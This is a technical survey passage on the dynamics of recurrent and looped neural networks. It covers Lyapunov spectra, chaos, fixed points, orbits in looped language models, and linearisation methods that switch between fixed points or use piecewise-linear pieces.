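Engelken and colleagues computed full Lyapunov spectra for the random network from the previous section. They removed each unit's connection to itself, so the diagonal entries of the Jacobian are −1 at every state. In continuous time, the sum of the exponents equals the sum of these entries, averaged over time, so the mean exponent stays at −1 even though stronger connections can spread the exponents out.

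At g = 10, the spectrum had the same shape in networks of 200, 500 and 10,000 units. Doubling the network therefore doubles the number of exponents near each value, and both the entropy rate and the attractor dimension grow in proportion to N. Such chaos, called extensive, is common in systems whose many parts interact only with their neighbours, but in this network every unit influences every other. *Lyapunov spectrum of random neural networks* (2026) has since calculated the spectrum in the limit of infinitely many units and also concludes that the chaos is extensive.

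The attractor fills only a small part of state space. Its dimension peaked at less than 10 per cent of N, so a chaotic network of 1,000 units has fewer than 100 effective dimensions. That is far fewer than 1,000, but still too many to make the motion easy to describe. A network ten times larger would have ten times as many dimensions.

As the gain increases, the largest exponent keeps rising, but the dimension and the entropy rate eventually fall, again because of saturation. At high gain, fewer units are in the middle of their range at any moment, so deviations can grow in fewer directions. Deviations grow faster in the directions that remain unstable, but the number of these directions falls quickly enough to lower the entropy rate.

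Engelken and colleagues derived a formula that shows this trade-off in a simpler network. It replaces its whole state at each step and uses a version of tanh made of straight segments, so saturated units have a slope of exactly zero. If p is the fraction of units that aren't saturated, the entropy rate per unit is

H/N = p [λ₁ − ½(1 − e^(−2λ₁))]

The bracket increases with λ₁, but p multiplies the whole expression. If λ₁ rose from 1 to 1.2 while p halved, the entropy rate would fall by about a third. A researcher who reported only the largest exponent would conclude that the chaos had become stronger.

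Engelken and colleagues measured how evenly the fastest-growing deviation was spread across the network's units and found that it involved the equivalent of about a third of them. The units that contributed most also changed over time, so silencing the top contributors at a given moment would probably not remove the instability.

Researchers often estimate dimension with principal component analysis, which counts the directions that hold most of the variance. These estimates differed between the units' summed inputs x and their activities tanh(x), and they levelled off at high gain, whereas the attractor dimension fell. A smooth, invertible change of coordinates doesn't affect the attractor dimension, but it can change the variance in every direction. For example, a closed loop that winds through 50 directions has an attractor dimension of 1 but could have up to 50 principal components.

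These results describe large networks better than small ones. Chaos appeared at a median gain of about 4 in networks of 50 units and about 1.1 in networks of 10,000 units. In many small networks, the researchers found no chaos at any gain they tried. Two small random networks with the same gain can therefore have very different exponents, so each needs its own measurement.

The spectrum also depends on the step size. Larger steps increased the number of positive exponents, the entropy rate and the dimension. Researchers should therefore compute the spectrum from the step map that the network uses, as they should for eigenvalues at fixed points.

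### Input that keeps changing

Unlike a fixed-point search, the QR algorithm doesn't require constant input, because it uses the Jacobians at the states the network visits while its input changes. Engelken and colleagues gave every unit its own random, rapidly fluctuating input and asked whether runs from different starting states would converge when given the same input sequence.

Stronger fluctuations in the input reduced the largest Lyapunov exponent, the entropy rate and the attractor dimension. With strong enough input, the entropy rate fell to zero and the runs converged on the same moving trajectory. The input pushed more units into saturation. It also made successive Jacobians less alike, so growth in one direction had less time to build up.

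The attractor dimension can then be zero even though the activity still moves through many dimensions. The input's history fully determines the state at each moment, so all the variety in the activity comes from the input. If each run received different noise, the states would spread out.

Input that changes over time doesn't always stabilize a network. In the alternating example, switching between two inputs turned decay into growth, and Engelken and colleagues mention networks of spiking neurons in which changing input can strengthen chaos. Computing the exponents under the kind of input the network will receive shows whether that input has a stabilizing effect.

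### What the exponents leave out

Lyapunov exponents measure how sensitive a network's motion is to small perturbations, but they don't show what the network computes. Each attractor in the three-bit network has a mirror image that stores the opposite memory. The units' activation functions have the same slopes at both, so the Jacobians and all the exponents are identical even though the outputs are opposite. The output weights also don't affect the exponents unless the outputs feed back into the network.

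The spectrum doesn't provide a single measure of complexity either. *Embedding stochastic dynamics in latent manifolds of recurrent neural networks* (2026) says there is no consensus on how to define the complexity of a chaotic system, and asks whether an attractor becomes more complex if the state moves around it twice as fast. Doubling the speed doubles every exponent and the entropy rate but leaves the attractor dimension unchanged, so the entropy rate and the dimension would give different answers.

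Estimating an exponent near zero requires a long run. At g = 1.1, the theoretical value is about 0.005, so a deviation takes 200 time units to grow by a factor of e, and a run of 100 units can't reliably distinguish weak chaos from a stable cycle. Engelken and colleagues typically simulated 1,000 to 10,000 time constants. With a time constant of 10 milliseconds, the longest of these runs covers 100 seconds, and a network trained on one-second trials may never operate for that long.

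Exponents calculated from a single long run describe only the attractor that run reaches. In Pazó's modified network, for example, a silent state with only negative exponents can coexist with chaos. Engelken and colleagues warn that trained networks often have several attractors, so negative exponents don't guarantee recovery from a large disturbance. Researchers need to repeat the calculation from many starting states, and even then they could miss an attractor with a small basin.

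Long averages also hide brief events, such as the temporary growth that M causes on its own. A network might amplify a small difference between two inputs during the first second of a trial, choose an answer and then settle. Its exponents would describe only the final resting state. To study the decision, one can multiply the Jacobians over that first second and find the singular values of the product, which are the factors by which deviations grew or shrank in that time.

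## Do trained networks settle, cycle or become chaotic?

The random networks in the last two sections have no task. Training changes a network's connections, and the trained network's state can move in any way that lets the readout give the right answer at the right time. Conventional recurrent networks usually receive a new input at each step, while looped language models repeat their layers on the same text before they predict the next token, so the evidence about looped models differs in kind.

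### Training a network that starts out chaotic

In *Generating Coherent Patterns of Activity from Chaotic Neural Networks* (2009), David Sussillo and Larry Abbott took random networks that were chaotic before training and taught them to produce chosen patterns, such as periodic waves. Their method, FORCE learning, feeds the output back into the network and changes only the output weights w. If r holds the units' activities and f is the target, each update computes the error and corrects the weights:

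e = wᵀr − f

new w = w − e P r / (1 + rᵀP r)

The matrix P starts as a multiple of the identity and shrinks along directions the activity has already taken. Each weight update reduces the error for the same activity from e to e / (1 + rᵀP r). If P starts as the identity and 1,000 units have a mean squared activity of 0.3, the first update divides the error by about 300.

The correction has to be this fast because the output is fed back into the network. Fast correction keeps the feedback close to the target from the start, so the network is trained with nearly the same signal that it will receive afterwards. If the feedback is strong enough, it suppresses the chaos, much as time-varying inputs did in Engelken and colleagues' random networks. Sussillo and Abbott found that initially chaotic networks learned faster and more accurately than networks that were silent without input, provided that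 the gain was not too high for the feedback to suppress the chaos.

In *Robust timing and motor patterns by taming chaos in recurrent neural networks* (2013), Rodrigo Laje and Dean Buonomano gave a chaotic network a brief input, recorded the path its state took, and trained the recurrent connections to reproduce that path despite noise. After training, the state returned to the path when disturbed, and a readout could use the state's position along the path to time a movement. After the trained path ended, the activity again became sensitive to small disturbances.

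Such a path need not pass near any fixed point. Consider the system dx₁/dt = 1, dx₂/dt = −x₂. It has no fixed point, but every state approaches the line x₂ = 0 and moves along it at speed 1. A search that minimises q would stop on the line at q = ½, which is far too large for a slow point. The Jacobian has eigenvalues −1 and 0 everywhere, so a push off the line dies out, while a push along it leaves the system permanently early or late.

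In Laje and Buonomano's network, long-run Lyapunov exponents would describe only the chaos after the trained trajectory ends. Analyzing the trajectory itself requires the product of the Jacobians along it.

### Gated networks with and without input

In *A recurrent neural network without chaos* (2017), Thomas Laurent and James von Brecht showed that LSTMs and GRUs with only two units can be chaotic when they receive no input. They also studied a larger LSTM they had trained to predict words. Nearby states separated when it received no input, but even distant starting states converged when it read text. A trained network can therefore be chaotic or stable depending on its input, so an analysis with the input set to zero may describe motion that never occurs during the task.

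They then designed a gated network that can't be chaotic without input:

h(t+1) = a ⊙ tanh(h(t)) + b ⊙ tanh(V u(t))

Here ⊙ multiplies the vectors unit by unit, and the gates a and b lie between 0 and 1 and depend on the state and the input. With zero input, the second term vanishes. Since |tanh x| is never larger than |x|, every nonzero activity shrinks at each step, regardless of the other units, and the state decays to zero. This proof doesn't extend to nonzero inputs, because the second term no longer vanishes. On word prediction, the network performed about as well as LSTMs of similar size, so that task doesn't seem to require a network that can be chaotic without input.

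Lyapunov exponents can describe a trained network while it processes real data. Engelken and colleagues used them to quantify how errors spread in trained networks. In *On Lyapunov Exponents for RNNs*, Ryan Vogt and colleagues (2022) computed the spectrum of exponents during training and found that it could indicate training stability across different settings.

### Why gradients explode along chaotic orbits

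Most recurrent networks learn by backpropagation through time, which calculates how a change in a parameter θ at one step affects the error at a later step. The effect of θ at step t on the state at step T is

A(h(T−1)) ⋯ A(h(t+1)) ∂F/∂θ

where A is the Jacobian of the step map F. This is the same product of Jacobians that defines the Lyapunov exponents. If the largest exponent λ is positive, the effect typically grows as e^(λ(T−t)). With λ = 0.1 per step, a parameter's effect grows about 10¹³-fold in 300 steps.

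In *On the difficulty of learning chaotic dynamics with RNNs*, Jonas Mikhaeil, Zahra Monfared and Daniel Durstewitz (2022) proved that gradients stay bounded when a network settles into a stable fixed point or cycle, but diverge along almost every chaotic orbit. FORCE learning can start with a chaotic network because it uses only the current error and doesn't propagate gradients backwards through time.

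A network that classifies reviews can avoid exploding gradients by not being chaotic, but a network that has to generate chaotic data on its own, such as a model of turbulent flow, must have a positive Lyapunov exponent to reproduce the data faithfully. Changing its architecture therefore can't remove the exploding gradients without also removing the behaviour it should learn. Mikhaeil and colleagues recommend resetting the state during training to one estimated from the data about every ln 2/λ steps, the time in which a small error doubles. For λ = 0.1, that is every seven steps. Resetting less often lets the gradients grow too large, while resetting more often hides the slower parts of the dynamics.

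### Language models that loop over depth

Looped language models update their state by h(r+1) = F(h(r), u), where r counts loops and u is the text. The text doesn't change between loops, so these models have the constant input that fixed-point analysis requires.

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) ran four models for 128 loops on 256 questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They measured how far the state after each layer was from its position at loop 128.

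| Model | Layers in the loop | Loops in training | Text added again at each loop | Behaviour over 128 loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro, 1.4 billion parameters | 24 | 4 | No | Keeps drifting |
| Huginn, 3.5 billion | 4 | 32 | Yes | Settles quickly |
| Retrofitted Llama, 1 billion | 6 | 32 | Yes | Settles quickly |
| Parcae, 770 million | 6 | 8 | Yes | Settles quickly |

In the models that settle, each layer has its own fixed point. Suppose the loop has two layers, B₁ and B₂, and the state x* returns to itself after both, so B₂(B₁(x*)) = x*. Let y* = B₁(x*) be the state between the layers. Then

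B₁(B₂(y*)) = B₁(B₂(B₁(x*))) = B₁(x*) = y*

so y* is a fixed point of the loop that starts one layer later. The same argument works for any number of layers. The points are usually different, so a settled model still moves around a cycle with one stop per layer. Whether we call this a fixed point or a cycle depends only on whether we look once per loop or after every layer.

The choice of starting layer doesn't affect stability either. If K₁ and K₂ are the Jacobians of the two layers at these points, the loop's Jacobian is K₂K₁ starting from one layer and K₁K₂ starting from the other. These matrices have the same eigenvalues, although their eigenvectors can differ, so researchers can calculate the time constants starting from any layer.

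### Orbits and drifts in Huginn

Jonas Geiping and colleagues, who introduced Huginn in 2025, had already seen two exceptions to settling. The states of some tokens moved in orbits, while others, which they called sliders, drifted steadily in one direction. To find out how common these exceptions are, Blayney and colleagues classified every token in the GSM8K test questions over 128 loops.

| Prompt before the question (Huginn) | Tokens not at a fixed point | Questions with at least one such token |
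|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02% | 0.76% |
| Short mathematics prompt | 0.01% | 0.45% |
| Long description of a persona | 0.14% | 2.81% |
| Padding of the same length as the persona | 0.05% | 0.83% |

Geiping and colleagues used the long prompt for their plots of orbits, so those plots show unusual cases from a setting that makes them more common. Padding of the same length had a smaller effect, which suggests that the prompt's content matters as well as its length. In the retrofitted Llama model, exceptions rounded to 0.00 per cent of tokens with every prompt.

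These percentages depend on a generous definition of a fixed point. A token counts as reaching one if its state has a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 with its final state in at least 90 per cent of the loops. A cosine of 0.95 corresponds to an angle of 18 degrees, so a state could keep circling within that angle and still count as settled. Blayney and colleagues chose the thresholds by inspecting trajectories and warn that the exact percentages vary with them. The data are better evidence that large orbits are rare than that 99.98 per cent of tokens stop moving.

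A rare motion can still affect an answer if it occurs at an important token. According to *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think*, orbits and drifts appear particularly on tokens that need extended computation. Blayney and colleagues examined the question that produced the largest orbit in Huginn and found that most measures of how attention is distributed stayed broadly consistent while the state circled. This suggests the orbit didn't disrupt the layers' general roles, but it doesn't show whether the orbit changed the answer.

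### Why some loops settle and others drift

The three models that settle add the text again at every loop, which researchers call input injection. Without injection, the text determines only the starting state, and the update itself is the same for every text. *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (2026) points out that isolated attracting fixed points then can't vary smoothly with the input. The text can at most determine which of a fixed set of attractors the state reaches, as a pulse does in the three-bit memory. A model without injection can still answer many questions by reading out its state before it settles, and Ouro's designers trained it for only four loops.

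Blayney and colleagues tested randomly initialised models to separate the effect of architecture from that of training, using 12 layers and five sets of starting weights. Every arrangement without injection was unstable. With injection, most arrangements settled, but normalising states the way Ouro does still produced instability. In another test, with 16 layers, some models with injection oscillated.

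They explain the effect of injection by separating out a linear part of the update:

h(r+1) = A h(r) + B e + R(h(r), e)

where e is the text, A carries the old state forward and R contains the nonlinear layers. Without injection, A is the identity. In the trained retrofitted models, injection gives A a spectral radius of 0.45 to 0.52. But A is not the Jacobian of the whole update, which also includes the derivative of R, so a spectral radius of A below 1 doesn't guarantee that the model will settle.

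*Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers* (2026) describes a network with eight variables that, at each step, keeps 0.368 of its old state and adds a tanh term with adjustable gain. The state settles at gains up to 0.25 and wanders without settling from 0.30. The linear part, A, is the same at every gain, so the condition on A does not ensure settling. A standard guarantee of settling assumes the steepest possible slope of tanh everywhere and covers only gains below 0.117, so it misses some networks that settle.

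The best evidence that the carried part matters comes from an experiment by Blayney and colleagues that changed almost nothing else. They trained Parcae models with 140 million parameters, replacing A with a single number ρ and using eight loops on average and never more than 16. When they ran the models for up to 128 loops, the size of the state and the quality of predictions stayed steady with ρ = 0.25, but with ρ = 1 the state kept growing and predictions got worse beyond the trained depth. Comparing Ouro with Huginn is less informative because those models differ in many other ways.

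### Equal accuracy, different motion

Networks with the same architecture and equal accuracy can have different dynamics. Kim (2026), in *Dynamical phase selection controls compute scaling in looped transformers*, trained 15 tiny looped transformers, each with a state of 16 numbers and a single input token. The token carried positive or negative evidence, and the network had to output the sign. In some trials, the evidence disappeared midway, so the network had to retain its decision. All 15 networks were 100 per cent accurate on new trials.

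Kim then placed each network at one decision and gradually increased the evidence for the other. In some networks, the fixed point for the old decision merged with a saddle and disappeared, which Kim calls the fold phase. In others, a rotating pair of modes became unstable, so the fixed point remained but the state began to circle around it. In a third group, the old decision stayed stable at every strength of evidence Kim tried. Of ten networks trained from different starting weights on one version of the task, five had folds, one had the rotating instability, one kept its old decision, and three were monostable, meaning they did not have two competing stable decisions.

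For networks with a fold, local derivatives predict how long a decision takes. Near the merger, only one direction is slow, and the position u along it obeys

u(t+1) = u(t) + gε + b u(t)²

where ε is the amount of evidence beyond the merger, and g and b are derivatives of the trained update. (This g is not the gain of a random network.) Treating time as continuous, the state needs the following time to escape from u = 0:

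∫₀^∞ du / (gε + bu²) = π / (2√(gbε))

If the evidence falls short of the merger by the same amount, there is a stable fixed point at u = −√(gε/b), with eigenvalue 1 − 2√(gbε). The escape time multiplied by the eigenvalue's distance from 1 is therefore π for any g and b. In seven networks with folds, Kim measured this product as 3.146 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.017.

Local analysis works here, at a point that is about to stop being a fixed point, provided that it includes the quadratic term. It also explains why a few problems can take very long. A problem 100 times closer to the merger takes 10 times as many loops. When problem difficulties are spread evenly, the share of problems still unfinished after N loops falls as 1/N². Kim confirmed this on 84,000 simulated problems.

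In the network with the rotating instability, by contrast, the fixed point becomes unstable before the decision changes. A pair of eigenvalues crosses modulus 1 at an evidence strength of 0.0386, with an angle that predicts one turn about every 42 loops. Just beyond this strength, the state keeps moving but stays near the old decision. It leaves only when the evidence is about 29 per cent stronger, so the eigenvalue crossing does not predict when the decision changes.

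The eigenvalues at rest didn't reliably indicate which behaviour would follow, so Kim had to track them while changing the evidence. The linear part of every network had a spectral radius of 0.90, which is below 1, even in the networks that later circled. The results show that networks with equal accuracy can have different dynamics, but these networks are very small and do one simple task, so they don't show how often this happens in language models.

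### Training a loop to settle

Ouro becomes less accurate when it runs for more loops than it did in training. Yang and colleagues tried to prevent this with a method called STARS, which combines their spectral-radius penalty with a varying number of loops during training.

The first experiments used small models that add two four-digit numbers. When normalisation left the carried state unrestricted, the state grew and accuracy eventually collapsed. Including the carried state in the normalisation kept it bounded, and it approached an attractor, but the answers there were often wrong. Penalising the size of the change between successive loops made little difference to either problem. With STARS, the model reached a fixed point and was 100 per cent accurate at every number of loops tested.

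The results for Ouro with 1.4 billion parameters were less complete. The table gives the average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, in per cent:

| Model | 2 loops | 4 loops | 8 loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Ouro | 64.52 | 67.41 | 55.09 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 65.25 | 70.46 | 52.97 |
| STARS | 66.90 | 74.18 | 65.55 |

Between four and eight loops, accuracy falls by 17.5 points after ordinary fine-tuning and by 8.6 points after STARS, so the penalty slows the decline but does not stop it. If the state had reached a stable fixed point with the right answer by loop four, further loops would not have changed the accuracy.

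Part of the improvement may come from training at greater depth. STARS sampled between one and 16 loops during fine-tuning, from a distribution that puts about one sample in six at eight loops or more, so the test at eight loops lies within its training range. But when Yang and colleagues compared the full method with versions that had only the varied loops or only the penalty, accuracy generally declined more slowly with the full method, which suggests that the penalty also helps. Training with STARS takes about twice as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning.

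How gradients pass through the loop can matter even without a penalty. In *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained Huginn-style models at a fixed depth of five loops and then ran them for 64. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose by more than 25 per cent in models trained by backpropagating through all five loops, but by at most 2 per cent in those trained by backpropagating through only the last two. This may be because full backpropagation can train the updates to work together over exactly five steps, whereas the shorter gradient rewards updates that improve the prediction from whatever state the model has reached.

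### Damping and solving for the fixed point

Movahedi, Milovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Fixed-Point Reasoners*, built a looped network for puzzles such as sudoku that stops when its state reaches a fixed point. For some inputs, the state oscillated around the fixed point instead. Their solution was to take only a fraction η of each update:

h(r+1) = (1 − η) h(r) + η F(h(r), u)

Damping leaves the fixed points where they are and changes each eigenvalue μ to 1 + η(μ − 1), exactly as a smaller time step does in a simulated network. For example, an eigenvalue of 0.9 + 0.6i has modulus 1.08, so its mode spirals outwards. With η = 0.25, it becomes 0.975 + 0.15i, whose modulus is 0.99, and the mode decays. Movahedi and colleagues proved that a small enough η stabilises any fixed point at which every eigenvalue has a real part below 1. Damping can't stabilise a saddle with a real eigenvalue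 of 1.05, because 1 + 0.05η is above 1 for every positive η.

Their network reduces η when it stops making progress. It decides when to finish by comparing the state with the full update F(h, u) rather than the damped next state, because a tiny η makes successive states almost identical even far from a fixed point. During training, the loop can also stop because η has become too small, in which case the state may not be near a fixed point.

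*Solve the Loop* (Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026) instead solves for the fixed point directly. A standard transformer proposes a prediction, and a smaller network refines it. A solver combines several recent states to find a fixed point of the refinement, stopping when the remaining change is small or it reaches a step limit. A 770-million-parameter model of this kind outperformed an ordinary transformer that had 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on twice as much text, so requiring a fixed point is compatible with good language modelling.

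During training, the first proposal moved closer to the fixed point, until Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad could remove the solver with little loss of accuracy. A model may therefore settle quickly because it starts close to the fixed point. A solver can also find fixed points that repel nearby states under the ordinary update, so its success doesn't prove that the loop would settle by itself.

### Does the remaining motion do any computation?

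Sumin Park and T. Konstantin Rusch, in *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (October 2026), studied the oscillations in Movahedi and colleagues' puzzle solver and in another looped solver called HRM. They separated the state near a solution into an oscillating part v and a remainder w:

v(r+1) = S v(r)

w(r+1) = A w(r) + C v(r)

The matrix C passes the oscillation on to the remainder, so a slowly shrinking oscillation keeps disturbing the remainder even if the remainder would settle quickly by itself. Suppose each loop multiplies the size of the oscillation by 0.98, but would multiply the size of the remainder alone by 0.90. Reducing the disturbance a thousandfold then takes about 342 loops instead of 66.

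A single intervention that removed the oscillation near the solution sped up settling and preserved the answer. In the Movahedi solver, factoring out the slowest mode shortened the median settling time by about a quarter. But when Park and Rusch kept suppressing the alternating motion before the answer had stabilised, accuracy fell. The same kind of motion can therefore help find a solution and then delay settling once the solution has been found. An eigenvalue at the fixed point can describe only this later stage.

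They also designed a solver that represents each token by complex numbers and gives the same output if all of a token's numbers rotate by the same angle. The state may keep rotating forever, so the solver's stopping test ignores this rotation. On difficult sudoku puzzles, it stopped after a median of 27 loops with 99.9 per cent of its answers correct, compared with 122 loops and 91.1 per cent for the Movahedi solver. These figures leave out the 2 per cent of puzzles on which the new solver failed to stop within the limit. The new solver also differs from the Movahedi solver in other ways, including a momentum term that improved its accuracy.

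The 8.9 per cent of wrong answers from the older solver show that a network can stop at a state that doesn't represent a solution. A network can also reach a solution without stopping there. *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse* (2026) trained looped transformers on sequences of 32 symbols, with one loop per symbol and a reward only for the final answer. The transformers were 100 per cent correct at loop 32 but only 22.3 per cent correct at loop 64. Training didn't require them to keep the answer, so they didn't store it at a fixed point.

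None of the evidence on whether leftover oscillation is useful comes from a large language model. Huginn's orbits may be part of a computation, a slow way of finishing one, or neither. To find out, researchers would have to suppress the orbits at different loops and compare the model's answers.

### When small changes look like convergence

Many studies test whether a state has settled by measuring how much it changes from one loop to the next. Huang and colleagues count a token in Huginn as converged once its state changes by less than 2 per cent per loop for the rest of the run. They say that their "fixed points" include states that are only approximately stationary.

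A state that rotates by one degree per loop passes this test because it changes by only 1.7 per cent of its length each time, but it completes a full circle every 360 loops and never settles. A state that grows by the same vector v at each loop also passes after about 50 loops, because its length is then about 50 times that of v. Its direction hardly changes after that, but it keeps moving away from any fixed location.

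Blayney and colleagues found this second effect in untrained models without input injection. The length of the states grew without limit, which pushed the cosine similarity between them towards 1 and made the models look as if they were converging. Similarly, the change between successive loops in Ouro fell to a low level, but the distance from the state at loop 128 showed that the model continued to drift. This can happen when steps shrink in proportion to 1/r, because their sum still grows without bound.

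The distance between each state and the final state is zero at the end of any run, even if the network hasn't settled. In a settled network, the distance becomes small early and stays small, whereas in a steadily drifting one it falls throughout the run.

The size of the model can also change the result. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) classified 10 to 19 per cent of tokens as convergent in the 1.4-billion-parameter Ouro model, and 93 to 96 per cent in the 2.6-billion-parameter one. We therefore can't assume that all Ouro models drift as the smaller one does. We also can't conclude from these percentages that the larger model would remain still over 128 loops.

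A more practical test is to replace each token's earlier states with its last one and measure how much accuracy falls. When a looped model predicts a new token, it normally uses information stored for earlier tokens at each loop. If the states of those tokens had settled, the information from the last loop should be enough. Huang and colleagues cite a test in which this replacement barely affected Huginn's accuracy on GSM8K but made Ouro's collapse, in line with the difference in their trajectories. In their own 1.6-billion-parameter model trained at a fixed depth, the replacement reduced accuracy from 50.6 to 21.2 per cent.

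Neither this test nor the shape of an orbit can establish chaos. The largest orbit that Blayney and colleagues found in the retrofitted Llama model combined several frequencies, which can happen without sensitivity to small changes. The evidence for chaos is much stronger in conventional networks, where researchers have measured how nearby states separate, including in an LSTM trained on text but run without input. Making the same measurement in a looped language model would require running it twice on the same text from almost identical starting states and tracking the difference between the runs for hundreds of loops.

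## Which methods extend linear analysis beyond one fixed point?

A linear system built at one fixed point is accurate only while the state stays nearby. To describe a whole trial, researchers need either several linear systems or equations that allow for curvature. Since 2023 they have also linearised networks along entire trajectories, which requires no fixed points.

### Switching between linear systems

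A search for fixed points returns a list of states, but no rule for which one to expand around when the network is somewhere between them. Consider dx/dt = x − x³, which has a repeller at 0 and attractors at −1 and 1. A state that starts just above 0 moves to 1, and the two linear systems along its way give these velocities:

| x | True velocity | Linear system at 0 | Linear system at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
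| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.20 |

If we approximate ẋ = x − x³ by its linearization at the nearest fixed point, the predicted velocity doubles as x rises past 0.5, where we switch from one fixed point to the next. Switching at x = 2/3 avoids the jump, but the prediction there is still 1.8 times the true velocity. This remaining error comes from the curvature of x − x³, and only more expansion points or a different function would remove it.

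Smith and colleagues tackled both parts by training a recurrent network together with a linear copy of it. The copy has its own state a. At each step, a small feedforward network E, which they call the expansion network, takes that state and returns the point e to expand around:

e = E(a(t))

a(t+1) = e + A(e) [a(t) − e] + B(e) [u(t) − u*]

A and B are the Jacobians of the recurrent network's step map F with respect to the state and the input, and u* is a constant input. The second equation omits the constant term F(e, u*) − e, so it is a correct expansion only if e is a fixed point. The training objective therefore includes a fixed-point penalty, the squared change that F makes to e. It also includes the task errors of the recurrent network and its linear copy, and a distance penalty, the squared distance between the two networks' states. In both synthetic tasks, the fixed-point penalty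 had a weight of 100, the distance penalty 10, and the task errors 1 to 3.

After training, E supplies a fixed point for any state, so no separate search is necessary. E can also return a continuous range of points, such as those along a line attractor, without storing a list of them.

The switching system had a substantially lower error than standard linearisation on two tasks, a three-bit memory with a 100-unit GRU and adding up one of two noisy signals with a plain 128-unit network. The error was the distance between the true state and the linear prediction as a fraction of the true state's length, averaged over ten sets of starting weights. In one respect, the standard method had an easier test, because it restarted from the true state at every step, while the switching system ran through each 25-step trial without being reset.

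In another respect, the comparison favoured the new method, because the switching system approximated a network that training had pushed to resemble it, while the standard method was applied to an ordinary network. The lower error may therefore come partly from better expansion points and partly from a network that is easier to linearise.

### Co-training changes the network

On the three-bit memory task, co-training changed the network's solution. The ordinary GRU had attractors at the eight memories and saddles between them. The co-trained GRU instead had eight marginally stable points, each typically with two or three eigenvalues within 0.025 of 1. A search with a looser cutoff found more marginally stable points where the saddles would have been. When Smith and colleagues started co-training from the ordinary GRU's finished weights, the network also switched to the marginally stable solution.

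In the new solution, by contrast, a marginal mode with eigenvalue 0.975 retains 53 per cent of a small disturbance after 25 steps, so the memories correct errors in such directions only slowly over a trial. Smith and colleagues suggest that co-training might make networks more robust, but say this needs larger studies. The marginal modes give some reason to doubt that co-training has this effect, at least for noise along those directions.

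The co-trained solution is unusually easy to interpret. At each memory, the researchers applied the input Jacobian to each of the six possible pulses and took the dot product of the result with the leading left eigenvectors, which measures how strongly the pulse drives the slow modes. The dot products were close to zero unless the pulse would flip a bit. At the memory (−1, 1, −1), for example, the slow modes respond to +1 on the first input but not to −1, which repeats the stored value.

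On the signal-adding task, co-training left the arrangement of fixed points largely unchanged. Like the co-trained network, an ordinary network had a line attractor with a leading eigenvalue of 1 in each context, although its other eigenvalues tended to have larger imaginary parts.

Smith and colleagues also applied their method to recordings of 202 neurons in a monkey making reaching movements. They put the co-trained pair inside LFADS, a model that infers firing rates from recorded spikes. E returned slightly different points over time, but the eigenvalues and eigenvectors were the same at every step of all 2,296 trials. A single linear system therefore described the movements, and its four leading frequencies closely matched those from jPCA, a method for finding rotations in neural data. This result is useful for understanding reaching, but it doesn't test the method's ability to switch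 between linear systems.

One could explain an existing network without altering it by freezing its weights and training only the expansion network, but the linear systems might then be less accurate. Smith and colleagues expect their method to fail only when switching between fixed points can't describe the dynamics, which would make a failure informative. However, the method could also fail because training went badly. In a large chaotic random network, where the state never comes near a fixed point, the penalties would conflict because an expansion point couldn't both be a fixed point and lie close to the state.

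### Networks made of linear pieces

The linear systems in the one-variable example would both be exact if the velocity rose with slope 1 up to x = 2/3 and then fell with slope −2. Some networks are built entirely from such straight pieces. Brenner, Hemmer and colleagues (2024), in *Almost-Linear RNNs Yield Highly Interpretable Symbolic Codes in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, designed a network that uses as few pieces as possible:

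h(t+1) = A h(t) + W φ(h(t)) + b

Here A is a diagonal matrix and b a constant vector. The function φ leaves most units unchanged and replaces negative values with zero in only P of them. Tamura and Tanaka use the same type of network, in which each on-off pattern of the P units has its own linear update:

h(t+1) = (A + W D) h(t) + b

D is a diagonal matrix with a 0 for each unit that is off and a 1 for every other unit. A 20-unit network would have 2²⁰ regions, or about a million, if every unit could switch off, but it has four if just two units can (P = 2).

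The linear system is exact up to the region's boundary. Its fixed point is (I − A − W D)⁻¹ b if the inverse exists and the result lies inside the region.

One can find cycles in the same way, by composing the linear updates of the regions that a cycle visits and solving for a state that returns to itself. Take the map

y → 2y − 4 max(0, y − ½)

which doubles y up to ½ and gives 2 − 2y above it. This is the chaotic map x → 4x(1 − x) in different coordinates, with x = sin²(πy/2). The fixed points of the two pieces are 0 and 2/3. For a cycle that alternates between the pieces, y must equal 2 − 2(2y), so y = 2/5, and the cycle visits 2/5 and 4/5. The product of the slopes is −4, so the cycle is unstable.

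With two regions, there are 1,024 sequences of length ten, and each gives one such equation. Solving them all gives every state that returns to itself after ten steps. With five regions, there would be almost 10 million sequences, though many would be impossible because the network never moves directly between some regions.

Brenner and colleagues trained their networks on data from other systems, including the Lorenz and Rössler equations, two classic three-variable chaotic systems. During training, they regularly replaced part of the network's state with observed data, which controls exploding gradients. For both systems, they report that the networks recovered the simplest piecewise-linear descriptions already known.

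Such a network learns to imitate a system from its data, so an analyst can use it to explain a tanh network only indirectly. The analyst would have to train it to reproduce the tanh network's activity, then check that the fixed points and cycles of the trained network also exist in the tanh network.

### Finding the smallest number of pieces

Small networks can be hard to train even when they have enough regions for the task, so Tamura and Tanaka start with a larger network (P = 10) and reduce it. They tested the method on two memory tasks and four chaotic systems with 5 to 9 fixed points. The chaotic systems included Chua systems, whose trajectories wind around several centres called scrolls, and the Dadras system, which has four "wings".

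| System | Minimal description, direct training | Minimal description, reduction and retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Chua, 3 scrolls | 23% | 82% |
| Chua, 4 scrolls | 3% | 49% |
| Chua, 5 scrolls | 3% | 8% |
| Dadras | 0% | 15% |
| Two-bit memory | 48% | 92% |
| Three-bit memory | 29% | 78% |

The figures for direct training are the share of 30 runs that succeeded. For the reduction method, Tamura and Tanaka calculated the share of reduced networks that succeeded for each of 30 original networks, then averaged these shares. Training the original network takes extra computation, but they estimate that on four of the six tasks the whole procedure still needed 2.7 to 4.3 times less computation than a direct search to reach a first success.

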